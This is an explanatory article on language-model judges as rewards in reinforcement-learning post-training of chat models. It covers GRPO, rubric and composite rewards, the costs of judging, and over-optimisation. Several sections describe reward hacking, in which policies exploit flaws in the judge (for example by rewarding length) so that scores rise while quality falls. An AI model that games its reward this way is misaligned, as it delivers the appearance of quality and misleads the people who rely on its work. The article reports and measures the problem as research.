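# Language-model judges as reward in training chat models: cost, reliability and the gaming of combined rewards

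## How a language model's score becomes a training signal

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a neural network that has learned to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to make responses with high rewards more likely.

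For many tasks, the reward now comes from a second language model, which reads the question and the response and returns a score or a verdict. Researchers call this model a judge, though "verifier", "grader" and "generative reward model" mean much the same thing. A judge can score anything for which someone can write a standard. But its score is a proxy for quality, and reinforcement learning raises the score whether or not quality improves.

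### One training step

In *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) divide a training step into three stages: rollout, reward evaluation and policy training. The policy is the model being trained. In the rollout stage, it generates responses to be scored, and each response is also called a rollout.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. It generated 16 responses to each prompt, choosing words with some randomness so that the responses differed. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, scored every response. The algorithm then compared the scores within each set of 16 and changed the policy's weights slightly before the next batch of prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model on a larger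 scale, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). That makes 512 responses to score at every step, which is why the time and price of judging matter.

Both teams used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its older rival, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate how good a response ought to be. GRPO does without that network and uses the other responses to the same prompt as the yardstick. If G responses have rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

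A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose a judge gives four responses 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6, so the scores differ from it by +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.4. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference, √(0.26/4), or about 0.255. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which shrinks the advantages to +1.02, +0.34, 0 and −1.36. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Training makes the 0.9 response more likely and the 0.2 response less likely. It does not push the 0.6 response in either direction, however good that response is, because its advantage is zero.

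A judge that marks everything 0.1 lower produces the same advantages, so uniform harshness does no harm. Shrinking all the gaps between scores in proportion doesn't change the advantages either. Scores of 0.63, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.56 give exactly the advantages above, and if gaps that small are only the judge's noise, the policy trains on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. When all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) had to tighten the step limit in its task for this reason, because every attempt would have won under the original limit.

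Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing favours questions whose answers vary little in correctness, but dropping the division reduces the weight on hard questions where only a few answers succeed, and these may be valuable to learn from. Some researchers now leave it out, so two papers that both report "GRPO" may have run somewhat different algorithms.

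The algorithm then uses the advantages to update the policy. For each response, it divides the probability under the current weights by the probability under the weights that generated it, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It then adjusts the weights to raise the total across responses. A cap on the ratio keeps any one batch from moving the policy too far. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response shares one advantage. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, object that this gives the sound parts of a medical answer the same advantage as the misleading parts.

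Most recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. For each response the policy generates, the policy's probability is divided by the starting model's, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek used 0.04 for its mathematics model but only 0.001 for R1. For R1, it also replaced the comparison model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only the drift since the last replacement.

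### Why chat needs a judge

The scorer doesn't have to be a language model. For mathematics, DeepSeek had the policy put its final answer in a fixed format and checked it by rule. For programming contests, it ran the code against test cases. These checks take little compute and are hard to game, but they don't work for tasks with no single correct answer. Zhao and colleagues give long-form question answering and creative writing as examples, and Zhang and colleagues add medical consultation. Rules and test cases can't determine whether a reply to a patient is clear, complete and safe.

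The split between rule-based checking and model-based judging does not follow subject lines exactly. StepFun, a Chinese developer, reports in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) that model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based mathematics checker by an average of 2.0% on science and mathematics tasks, over 450 steps of training.

The reward model is the oldest of several designs for scoring responses with a model. It is a language model with an added output that returns one number and no explanation. Developers train it on pairs of responses, each labelled with the better one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that response y0 beats response y1 is 1/(1 + exp(R(y1) − R(y0))), so equal scores mean even odds, and a response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of winning. People once supplied the labels, but for R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek used its own DeepSeek-V3.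 The model compared each pair four times with the responses in random order, because language models tend to favour one position. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point, 66,000 in all.

A judge in the strict sense writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. A pointwise judge grades one response at a time. In the simplest baseline of Gunjal and colleagues, the judge gave a score from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. A pairwise judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the form that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes, it writes a critique before naming the winner. A choice between two responses does not directly give a reward for either one, so StepFun compares every response with the same fixed reference answer and uses the win rate as the reward.

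A rubric judge works through a list of criteria for the particular prompt and marks each one met or not met. Gunjal and colleagues turn the marks into a reward by a normalised weighted sum:

r = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is that criterion's weight. They assign weights of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls, which they phrase as mistakes to avoid.

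A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin might ask about ibuprofen. The rubric might require a warning about bleeding (essential), a referral to a doctor or pharmacist (important), an alternative painkiller (optional), and no advice to stop the warfarin (pitfall). A response that meets every criterion except the referral scores (1.0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9, or about 0.76.

Small choices in this formula change what the policy learns. Other teams phrase the pitfall as a fault and give it a negative weight, −0.9 here. *RAR^2* (2026) leaves negative weights out of the denominator, so the response above earns 0.65. If it also tells the user to stop the warfarin, it earns 0.20, a loss of 0.45. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the absolute value of every weight in the denominator and gives credit for each fault avoided, so the same mistake lowers the reward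 by 0.31, from 0.76 to 0.45. *V-Rubrics* (2026) is stricter than both, because a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit that the response earned elsewhere.

Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight to make rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Under GRPO with the standard-deviation division, dividing by the total weight has no effect, because all responses to a prompt share the same total weight and it cancels. It does matter if a trainer drops the standard-deviation division or adds another score to the rubric reward. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. With this method the developer doesn't have to tune weights, but can't see how the judge combined the criteria.

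### From a constitution to a rubric for every prompt

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of written criteria to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic had a language model compare responses against a fixed list of principles, then trained a reward model on its preferences together with human ones. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *LLM Judges as Reward Models* (Henry, 2024), a blog post for the judge-model company Atla, reports that Anthropic's model was more harmless than those trained on human feedback and about as helpful. It also reports that Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that people rated models trained on AI feedback and on human feedback about equally for summaries and dialogue. In 2024, Rule Based Rewards put short written rules directly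 into the reward for safety, without an intermediate model trained on preferences. In 2025, work on rubrics replaced rules shared by all prompts with criteria specific to each prompt.

Reports on large commercial and open models now describe the use of judges. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes rewards from rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models. StepFun uses its pairwise judge for general chat and a rubric judge for research reports, giving a middle mark for criteria that a report partly satisfies. *AgentOmnia* (2026) covers models that carry out tasks with tools. Its reward system sends each rollout to rules, a rubric judge or both, and uses a judge when a rule check fails to run. Zhao and colleagues say that Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-R1 also use generative reward models, but the term fits R1 only loosely, since DeepSeek's own report describes a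 model that outputs a single number and was trained on a judge's labels.

### Fixed metrics and composite rewards

Long before language-model judges existed, researchers scored generated text with formulas that compare it with a reference text, usually written by a person. A score from an unchanging formula or a small frozen model is called a fixed metric.

BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures what share of the response's words and short word sequences, normally up to four words long, also occurs in the reference, and it penalises responses that are too short. ROUGE comes from summarisation and mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the response. METEOR matches single words, accepts word stems and synonyms as matches, and deducts points when the matching words are out of order. BERTScore uses a small language model, BERT, to convert every token into a list of numbers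 that reflects its meaning in context. It then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities.

If the reference is "Take the tablet with food", the response "Take the tablet without food" shares four of its five words but means the opposite. "Have your pill at mealtimes" is good advice but shares none. METEOR can match "pill" with "tablet", and BERTScore should register some similarity between the whole phrases, but neither measures whether the advice is right. Fixed metrics are attractive because they cost almost nothing to run and always give the same text the same score.

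That makes it tempting to add the two kinds of score together. A composite reward is a sum such as

R = w1*r1 + w2*r2

where r1 might be a judge's score and r2 a ROUGE score. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a response that earns 0.8 from the judge and 0.4 from ROUGE receives 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68. *V-Rubrics* has a reward of this shape, with a check of the final answer as one term and the rubric score as the other. DeepSeek added the proportion of words in the user's language to R1's reward, to stop the model from mixing English and Chinese, and accepted a slight loss of performance for it. The GLM-5 team's argument for blending is that rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express, while generative judges resist exploitation better but give more variable scores. Whether a blend keeps the virtues of its parts depends on how the terms interact during training, which the weights alone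 do not settle.

### Over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this field, it takes the form of over-optimisation, which means continuing to train after increases in reward stop improving the responses. When the policy gets its reward by exploiting flaws in the scorer, researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the human labeller with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and on these labels they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies to raise the proxy's score and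 tracked how the gold score changed.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, levelled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Early in training the α term dominates and the gold score rises almost in proportion to d. Because log d keeps growing, the bracket shrinks and eventually turns negative. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score is back where it began once d reaches about 2.7 times that value. A smaller β therefore means a later and higher peak, and β fell steadily as the proxies grew larger. (The formula fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.)

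Gao and colleagues separate two causes, the first of which is noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus random error, then selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for lucky errors, and when quality and error have equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind slows the rise in true quality but cannot cause a fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the proxy being unreliable on text unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may have learned to reward length. The policy then writes answers much longer than any in the data, and at those lengths longer answers are no longer better. This is also a reason for caution about the usual test of a judge, which measures how often it agrees with people or a stronger judge on a fixed set of responses, because the policy's responses do not stay within that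 set.

In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. In practice, developers often just stop early. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

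*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that learn from preference pairs with no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied a question the original work left open, which is how far one can train on a given amount of preference data before risking over-optimisation. They conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

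One obvious response to over-optimisation is iterated training, in which developers collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that k rounds would add β·d·log k to the final gold score, assuming α and β stay the same from round to round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated training with small models over four rounds. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the gains flattened after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The best method was also the most laborious, because it trained each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original state every time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised state often failed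 to recover.

As Gao and colleagues point out, the gold model in these experiments is not a person, so the experiments cannot reveal any gap between its preferences and what people want. Studies of judges have the same limitation. They usually pair a training judge, whose scores the policy learns to raise, with a reference judge, a stronger model or a panel that only evaluates and that papers also tend to call "gold". The curves were measured on reward models that output a single number, and they may not hold for judges that reason in text. Such judges may be harder to exploit, as the GLM-5 team suggests, but they do not usually get the refresh that helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. In the training setup that Zhao and colleagues describe, the judge stays frozen throughout while the policy keeps changing.

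## What judging costs in time, hardware and money

The time and hardware that judging takes vary widely between published training runs. In one run, judging took 7% of each step. In another, the judge occupied half of a cluster of 64 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run language models). In a third, judging took most of the run's 26 hours. The figures vary because the runs differ in how many verdicts they needed, how much text the judge wrote for each verdict, and how long everything else took.

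### Three runs

The 7% figure comes from *RollPacker*, by Wei Gao (not the Gao of OpenAI's over-optimisation study), Zhao and colleagues (2025). The team trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs, and a seven-billion-parameter judge scored its responses. Each step used 128 prompts, with eight responses to each. Generating the responses took 71% of the time, judging them 7%, and updating the weights 22%. By comparison, rule-based scoring of mathematics problems took 5%, and running test cases for programming problems took 13%.

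The judge's share was low partly because generation was slow. Three quarters of the responses were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,000, and the step could not continue until the last one finished. An instantaneous judge would have cut this run's time by only about 7%, making it about 8% faster (1/0.93 ≈ 1.075).

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used judges with four or eight billion parameters that reasoned in writing before giving a score from 0 to 9. They trained the policy on four servers, each with eight A100 GPUs, and hosted the judge on four more. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step. Each run therefore reserved the 64 GPUs for a total of about 7,680 GPU-hours, including 3,840 for the judge, though the judge's GPUs were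 not necessarily busy the whole time.

Liu and colleagues also had to train the judge. They first trained it to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in two or three passes through the data, each taking about ten hours on eight A100s. They then ran 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 A100s, at about 20 hours per 100 steps. The total is 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, excluding the computing that gpt-oss-120b needed to label some 164,000 examples. A judge that gave its score without reasoning needed only one or two passes, or roughly 80 to 160 GPU-hours if each pass took as long. The judge is trained only once, so a developer who uses it to train many policies spends fewer GPU-hours on it per policy.

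The 26-hour run was much smaller. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on a single workstation GPU, an RTX 6000 PRO. The judge, again gpt-oss-120b, checked one rubric criterion per call and ran on the servers of Groq, a company that specialises in running models fast. The team reports that judging dominated the 26 hours and that the weight update was quick by comparison, but gives no breakdown of the time. Its power log shows that the GPU drew 200 to 300 watts on average out of a possible 600, which fits this account but is weak evidence for it, because generating text also leaves much of a GPU idle.

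### Counting the calls

The number of judge calls in a step follows from the design of the reward. With P prompts, G responses to each prompt, K criteria in each rubric and b criteria per call, a pointwise judge needs

calls = P × G × ⌈K/b⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the judge gives one overall score instead of working through a rubric, the last factor is 1.

The RollPacker run needed 128 × 8 = 1,024 calls per step at one call per response. Ahmadi and colleagues used one prompt and six responses per step, and their rubrics had between 4 and 25 criteria, so a step needed between 24 and 150 calls. Judging dominated their run despite needing fewer calls, because six responses of at most 1,024 tokens don't take long to generate and every call to an outside server adds a delay. If the 26 hours cover the 1,000 steps shown in the team's training curves, each step took about 94 seconds.

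A rubric multiplies the calls quickly at larger scale. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Each step had 120 prompts and eight responses to each, or 960 responses. In the sample that they used to measure costs, the rubrics had 11.6 criteria on average. Checking the criteria one at a time would have taken about 11,100 calls per step. The training judges checked up to three at a time, which brought the average down to 4.3 calls per response and about 4,100 per step. (Dividing 11.6 by three gives only 3.9, but a rubric with ten criteria needs a fourth call for the last one.)

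Pairwise judging grows faster. To compare every response with every other response to the same prompt, the judge needs

calls = P × G × (G − 1)/2

because each of the G responses meets G − 1 others, and each meeting involves two of them. Eight responses make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the work. The number doubles again if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

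Liu and colleagues tried this with groups of eight, rewarding each response with its win rate against the other seven. Training took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. The formula gives 28/8 = 3.5 times as many calls if the judge compares each pair once, and seven times as many if it compares each pair in both orders. Each call also includes two responses instead of one. At six times the duration, their 1,200 steps would have taken about 30 days, and they did not attempt larger experiments with pairwise judges. StepFun avoids the problem by comparing each response only once, against a fixed reference answer.

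### Reading is cheap and writing is slow

Two calls can differ enormously in cost. A language model reads its input many tokens at a time, but it writes its output one token at a time, and for every new token the GPU has to load the model's weights from memory again. Zhao and colleagues approximate the time that a model needs to write the next token of every text in progress as

t = A × (total tokens in those texts) + max(B, C × number of texts) + D

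The constants A, B, C and D depend on the hardware and the model, and the team measures them in advance. B is the time needed to load weights. As long as B is larger than C × number of texts, adding another text takes the GPU almost no extra time. A judge that receives responses a few at a time therefore leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused. When Gao and colleagues reserved a GPU for their seven-billion-parameter judge, the GPU's processing units were busy only about 22.6% of the time.

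Written reasoning is the other large factor. Liu and colleagues trained versions of their eight-billion-parameter judge with low, medium and high reasoning effort, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per score, respectively. Their batch size was 1,024, but they do not specify whether that counts prompts or responses. If it counts responses, the judge wrote about 44,000 tokens of reasoning per step at low effort and about a million at high effort. If it counts prompts, both figures are eight times larger. However, the policies trained with the low-effort judge gamed it more severely.

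Plesner and colleagues measured a much cheaper arrangement. They ran Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, on their own hardware, and it graded one HealthBench response in about 0.51 seconds on one H100 GPU. At that rate, they estimate that grading the 96,000 responses in a 100-step run would take about 14 GPU-hours. Training the eight-billion-parameter policy took about 24 GPU-hours, so even this judge would have increased GPU time by more than half.

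Liu and colleagues' judge occupied 32 GPUs for six minutes per step. That is either 11 or 1.4 GPU-seconds per response, depending on what the batch size counts. Both figures are higher than Gemma's 0.51, partly because they come from older A100 hardware and count reserved time, and partly because Gemma generated so little text. In the cost sample, Gemma read about 5,400 tokens per graded response and wrote 91, over about four calls.

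Zhao and colleagues, who worked with longer texts, trained policies on mathematics problems with a reward that added a judge's score to a rule-based check. They allowed the judge up to 20,000 tokens per verdict, compared with 15,000 for the policy. In one baseline, generation, judging and training each had their own GPUs. With the fastest split they found, the judge had as many GPUs as generation in all four model combinations.

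| Run | Hardware | Responses per step | What judging took | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 32 H800 | 1,024 | 7% of step time | measured |
| Liu and colleagues | 64 A100 | 1,024 or 8,192 | 32 of the 64 GPUs | reported allocation |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | 1 RTX 6000 PRO, judge on Groq's servers | 6 | most of about 26 hours | team's statement, no breakdown |
| Plesner and colleagues | H100 | 960 | about 14 GPU-hours, beside about 24 for the policy | extrapolated from 0.51 measured seconds per response |
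| Zhao and colleagues | 32 to 128 H20 | not given | 25% to 37.5% of the GPUs | allocation tuned for speed |

### Token prices and token counts

Many teams pay a provider for each token the judge reads or writes instead of hosting the judge themselves. On the HealthBench cost sample of Plesner and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 per 1,000 graded responses and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $99.70. Gemma 4 31B cost $0.77, Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45, and GPT oss 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cost $0.08. The researchers counted the calls and tokens, but two of the prices are uncertain. The provider reported no price for Gemma 4 26B, so the researchers used a list price, and the price for GPT oss 20B came from a provider that charged about a third of the list price.

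Opus cost about 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B, mostly because of its price per token. Averaged over input and output, Opus cost about $6.25 per million tokens and Gemma about $0.08, a factor of roughly 76. Opus also used 3.9 times as many tokens (21,321 per response against 5,514), and 76 × 3.9 gives the 296. Much of the difference in tokens came from how the team used the models. Opus served as a reference judge, so it checked one criterion per call with a medium amount of reasoning, whereas Gemma checked up to three with little reasoning. Under the same settings, Opus used 1.44 times as many tokens.

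A judge's cost depends on how many tokens it writes as well as its price per token, so a judge that reasons at length can lose the whole advantage of a low price. Before training, Plesner and colleagues screened 52 candidate judges on the same set of responses with the same settings. Opus cost $1.43 for the whole set and Gemma 4 26B cost less than two cents. Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an average price per token less than half that of Opus, but it cost $1.56 because it wrote about 459,000 tokens, compared with 2,200 for Opus. It also took 28 seconds per response, compared with 1.4 for Opus.

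At the per-response prices from the cost sample, judging the 96,000 responses in a training run would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma 4 26B. The Opus figure is hypothetical, since Plesner and colleagues never trained a policy with Opus as the judge because of the cost. Both figures assume that responses stay as long as those in the sample, and they may not. In the team's runs on legal and financial questions, the average response grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, and the judge has to read all of it. Some providers offer discounts for repeated input, which would lower the bill.

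### Checking several criteria in one call

The simplest way to save is to check more criteria in each call. A judge that checks criteria one at a time has to reread the whole conversation for each one. With three criteria per call, Ahmadi and colleagues' largest rubrics would need nine calls per response instead of 25, or 54 per step instead of 150.

In a comparison by Plesner and colleagues, Opus graded three criteria per call with little reasoning and agreed with its own more careful verdicts on 95.5% of criteria, while using about 63% fewer tokens on the sample used to measure cost. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because Opus was only 97.5% consistent when it repeated the cheaper procedure. The comparison changed both the batch size and the amount of reasoning, so it can't separate their effects. A weaker judge's verdicts may also change more than Opus's did.

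### Judging while the policy is still writing

The few long responses that kept the judge's share of step time so low in the RollPacker run also allow judging to overlap with generation. Most responses finish early, so the judge can score them while the policy is still writing the rest. Only the last few verdicts then lengthen the step.

Gao and colleagues found that training was faster with this arrangement than when scoring began only after all responses were complete. It was 1.48 times as fast for a 7-billion-parameter policy on 16 H800 GPUs, 1.35 times for 14 billion on 32, and 1.18 times for 32 billion on 64. The larger policies also had higher length limits (16,000 and 32,000 tokens, against 8,000 for the smallest), so generation took up more of each step and there was less time to save.

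These gains are larger than the 8% that the earlier measurement would have shown if judging had taken no time. The tasks here were an even mix of mathematics, programming and general questions, and only the general questions went to the judge. Programs that hung until their 30-second limit slowed scoring, and RollPacker had already shortened generation by moving prompts with very long responses into separate steps. The gain from overlapping judging alone is probably smaller.

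### Sharing GPUs and moving them between jobs

Overlap still leaves the judge's own GPUs idle much of the time, so RollPacker puts the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. It uses an Nvidia feature that lets two programs run on one GPU at once, which made steps up to 1.25 times as fast as sharing without it. GPU memory is the main obstacle, because the policy already fills most of it. RollPacker therefore keeps most of the judge's layers in the computer's ordinary memory and copies each to the GPU as it is needed. Overlapping the copying with computation made scoring up to 1.4 times as fast for the longest responses. Both speedups were measured on H800s.

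PivotRL, a system from Zhao and colleagues, moves whole GPUs between generation, judging and training as the work changes. At the start of a step, all of them may generate responses. As finished responses pile up, some GPUs unload the model being trained and load the judge, and when enough scores are in, some switch to training. PivotRL keeps copies of both models in ordinary memory, so a switch takes seconds. Loading took about one second for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and nine for one with 122 billion.

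Each switch interrupts work, so PivotRL estimates whether it is worth making:

benefit = 60 seconds × (new speed − current speed) − work lost during the switch

Suppose moving four GPUs to the judge would raise the whole system's speed by 500 tokens per second, a gain of 30,000 tokens over 60 seconds. If those GPUs were producing 2,000 tokens per second and the switch takes five seconds, the switch loses 10,000 tokens. PivotRL makes the switch because the gain is larger than the loss. The 60 seconds is a guess at how long the advantage will last. Values from 60 to 120 worked about equally well, while much shorter ones made the system switch too rarely and much longer ones made it switch too often.

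On up to 128 H20 GPUs, PivotRL processed 1.81 to 2.05 times as many tokens per second as a system in which all GPUs took turns at the three jobs, and 1.50 to 1.95 times as many as one with fixed groups of GPUs for each job. In a full training run, it reached the same reward and test accuracy in about 30 hours, while the other two took more than 50. PivotRL's planning contributes to the speedup. In two of the setups, PivotRL was 1.95 and 1.61 times as fast as fixed groups, while a simple rule that moved GPUs according to how full their memory was ran 1.31 and 1.05 times as fast.

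PivotRL also fills idle time in generation and training, so only part of this gain comes from more efficient judging. It has been tried only on mathematics with very long responses and verdicts. A chat model with short answers and a judge that writes a few words would leave less idle time to fill.

### Asking the strong judge only when it matters

All of these methods have the judge score every response. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send it fewer. A conventional reward model, which is fast but easier to game, first compares two responses and estimates how uncertain its preference is. If the uncertainty is high, the pair goes to a strong judge that reasons before deciding. Otherwise, the reward model's preference stands.

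The average cost per pair is then

cost = c_RM + q × c_J

where c_RM is the cost of the reward model, c_J that of the judge, and q the share of pairs that go to the judge. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so if a fifth of them were uncertain, the judge would make five or six comparisons per prompt instead of 28. (The fifth is an illustration, not a result.)

Xu and colleagues compared routing pairs to the judge by uncertainty with routing them at random, at the same total cost. Routing by uncertainty did significantly better on benchmarks for reward models, and it also improved the policies trained with it. Random routing is the right comparison because any extra calls to a better judge should help somewhat, and comparing against it tests whether uncertainty picks out the pairs where they help most.

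The method depends on the reward model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If its confidence falls as the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data, pairs go to the judge at the point where over-optimisation would otherwise begin. But a policy might also find responses that the reward model prefers confidently and wrongly, and those pairs would never reach the judge.

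### What a fixed metric would save

BLEU needs no GPU or provider. For a 500-word response, it looks up 500 single words, 499 pairs, 498 triples and 497 sequences of four in the reference text, or 1,994 look-ups in total. At that length, the 1,024 responses in a RollPacker step would need about two million look-ups. An ordinary processor core should finish them in a few seconds, though this is estimated from the number of operations, not timed. Gemma 4 26B would need almost nine minutes on an H100 to grade the same number of HealthBench responses, at 0.51 seconds each.

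The gain from the switch depends on the run. Switching would have saved Gao and colleagues at most 7% of the step, freed 32 GPUs for five days for Liu and colleagues, and removed most of the waiting for Ahmadi and colleagues. But BLEU needs a reference answer for every prompt, and if people have to write those answers, paying them could easily cost more than the $43 needed to use Gemma for the whole run.

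## Weak and strong judges on medical and science questions

A cheap judge saves money only if the policy it trains performs well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared a weak judge with a strong one. They trained the same policy with each judge and used a panel of three stronger models to check what the judges had rewarded. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had peaked. The strong judge largely prevented this. But when the panel compared answers without seeing the rubric, it usually preferred the untrained model's answers, even over those from the policy trained with the strong judge.

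The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on prompts from the medical and science parts of RubricHub, a public dataset with rubrics written by language models. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. All four runs, one for each pairing of judge and subject, used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, at most 2,000 tokens per response, and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Each run took about a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. For every response, the judge received the whole rubric in one call and returned a short explanation and a verdict of met or not met for each criterion.

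The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three companies. It used the same grading instructions as the training judges, so any difference in verdicts comes from the models. The panel only graded responses to 300 evaluation prompts at intervals during each run and had no influence on training.

### What 83% agreement means

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of seven candidate judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each subject. They also compared the judges' verdicts with labels from medical and science experts, which covered about 3,200 criteria per subject on a different set of responses.

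| Judge and subject | Agreement with panel | Credited, but panel refused | Refused, but panel credited | Macro-F1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 80.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B was among the cheapest judges in the price comparison by Plesner and colleagues, but it agreed with the panel on 90% to 91% of criteria, so a cheap judge is not necessarily weak.

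The two error columns are shares of all verdicts, which makes the weak judge look more reliable than it is. The panel gave the policy a reward of about 0.25 at the start of training. If it therefore accepts 250 of 1,000 medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini rejects 68 of those and credits the other 182. It also credits 103 that the panel rejects, so 36% of its 285 credits are wrong by the panel's standard. For GPT-OSS-120B, 48 of 266 credits are wrong, or 18%. GPT-4o-mini agrees with the panel nine points less often, but its share of undeserved credits is twice as high, even before the policy has adapted to either judge.

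These figures treat the panel as correct, but the last column of the table is a reason for caution. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that the experts agree with and the share of the experts' "met" labels that the judge also gives. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for "not met". The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, no better than GPT-OSS-120B. When the strong training judge and the panel disagree, the panel is not obviously right. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so they may well share some mistakes. The experts had also labelled responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to satisfy these judges.

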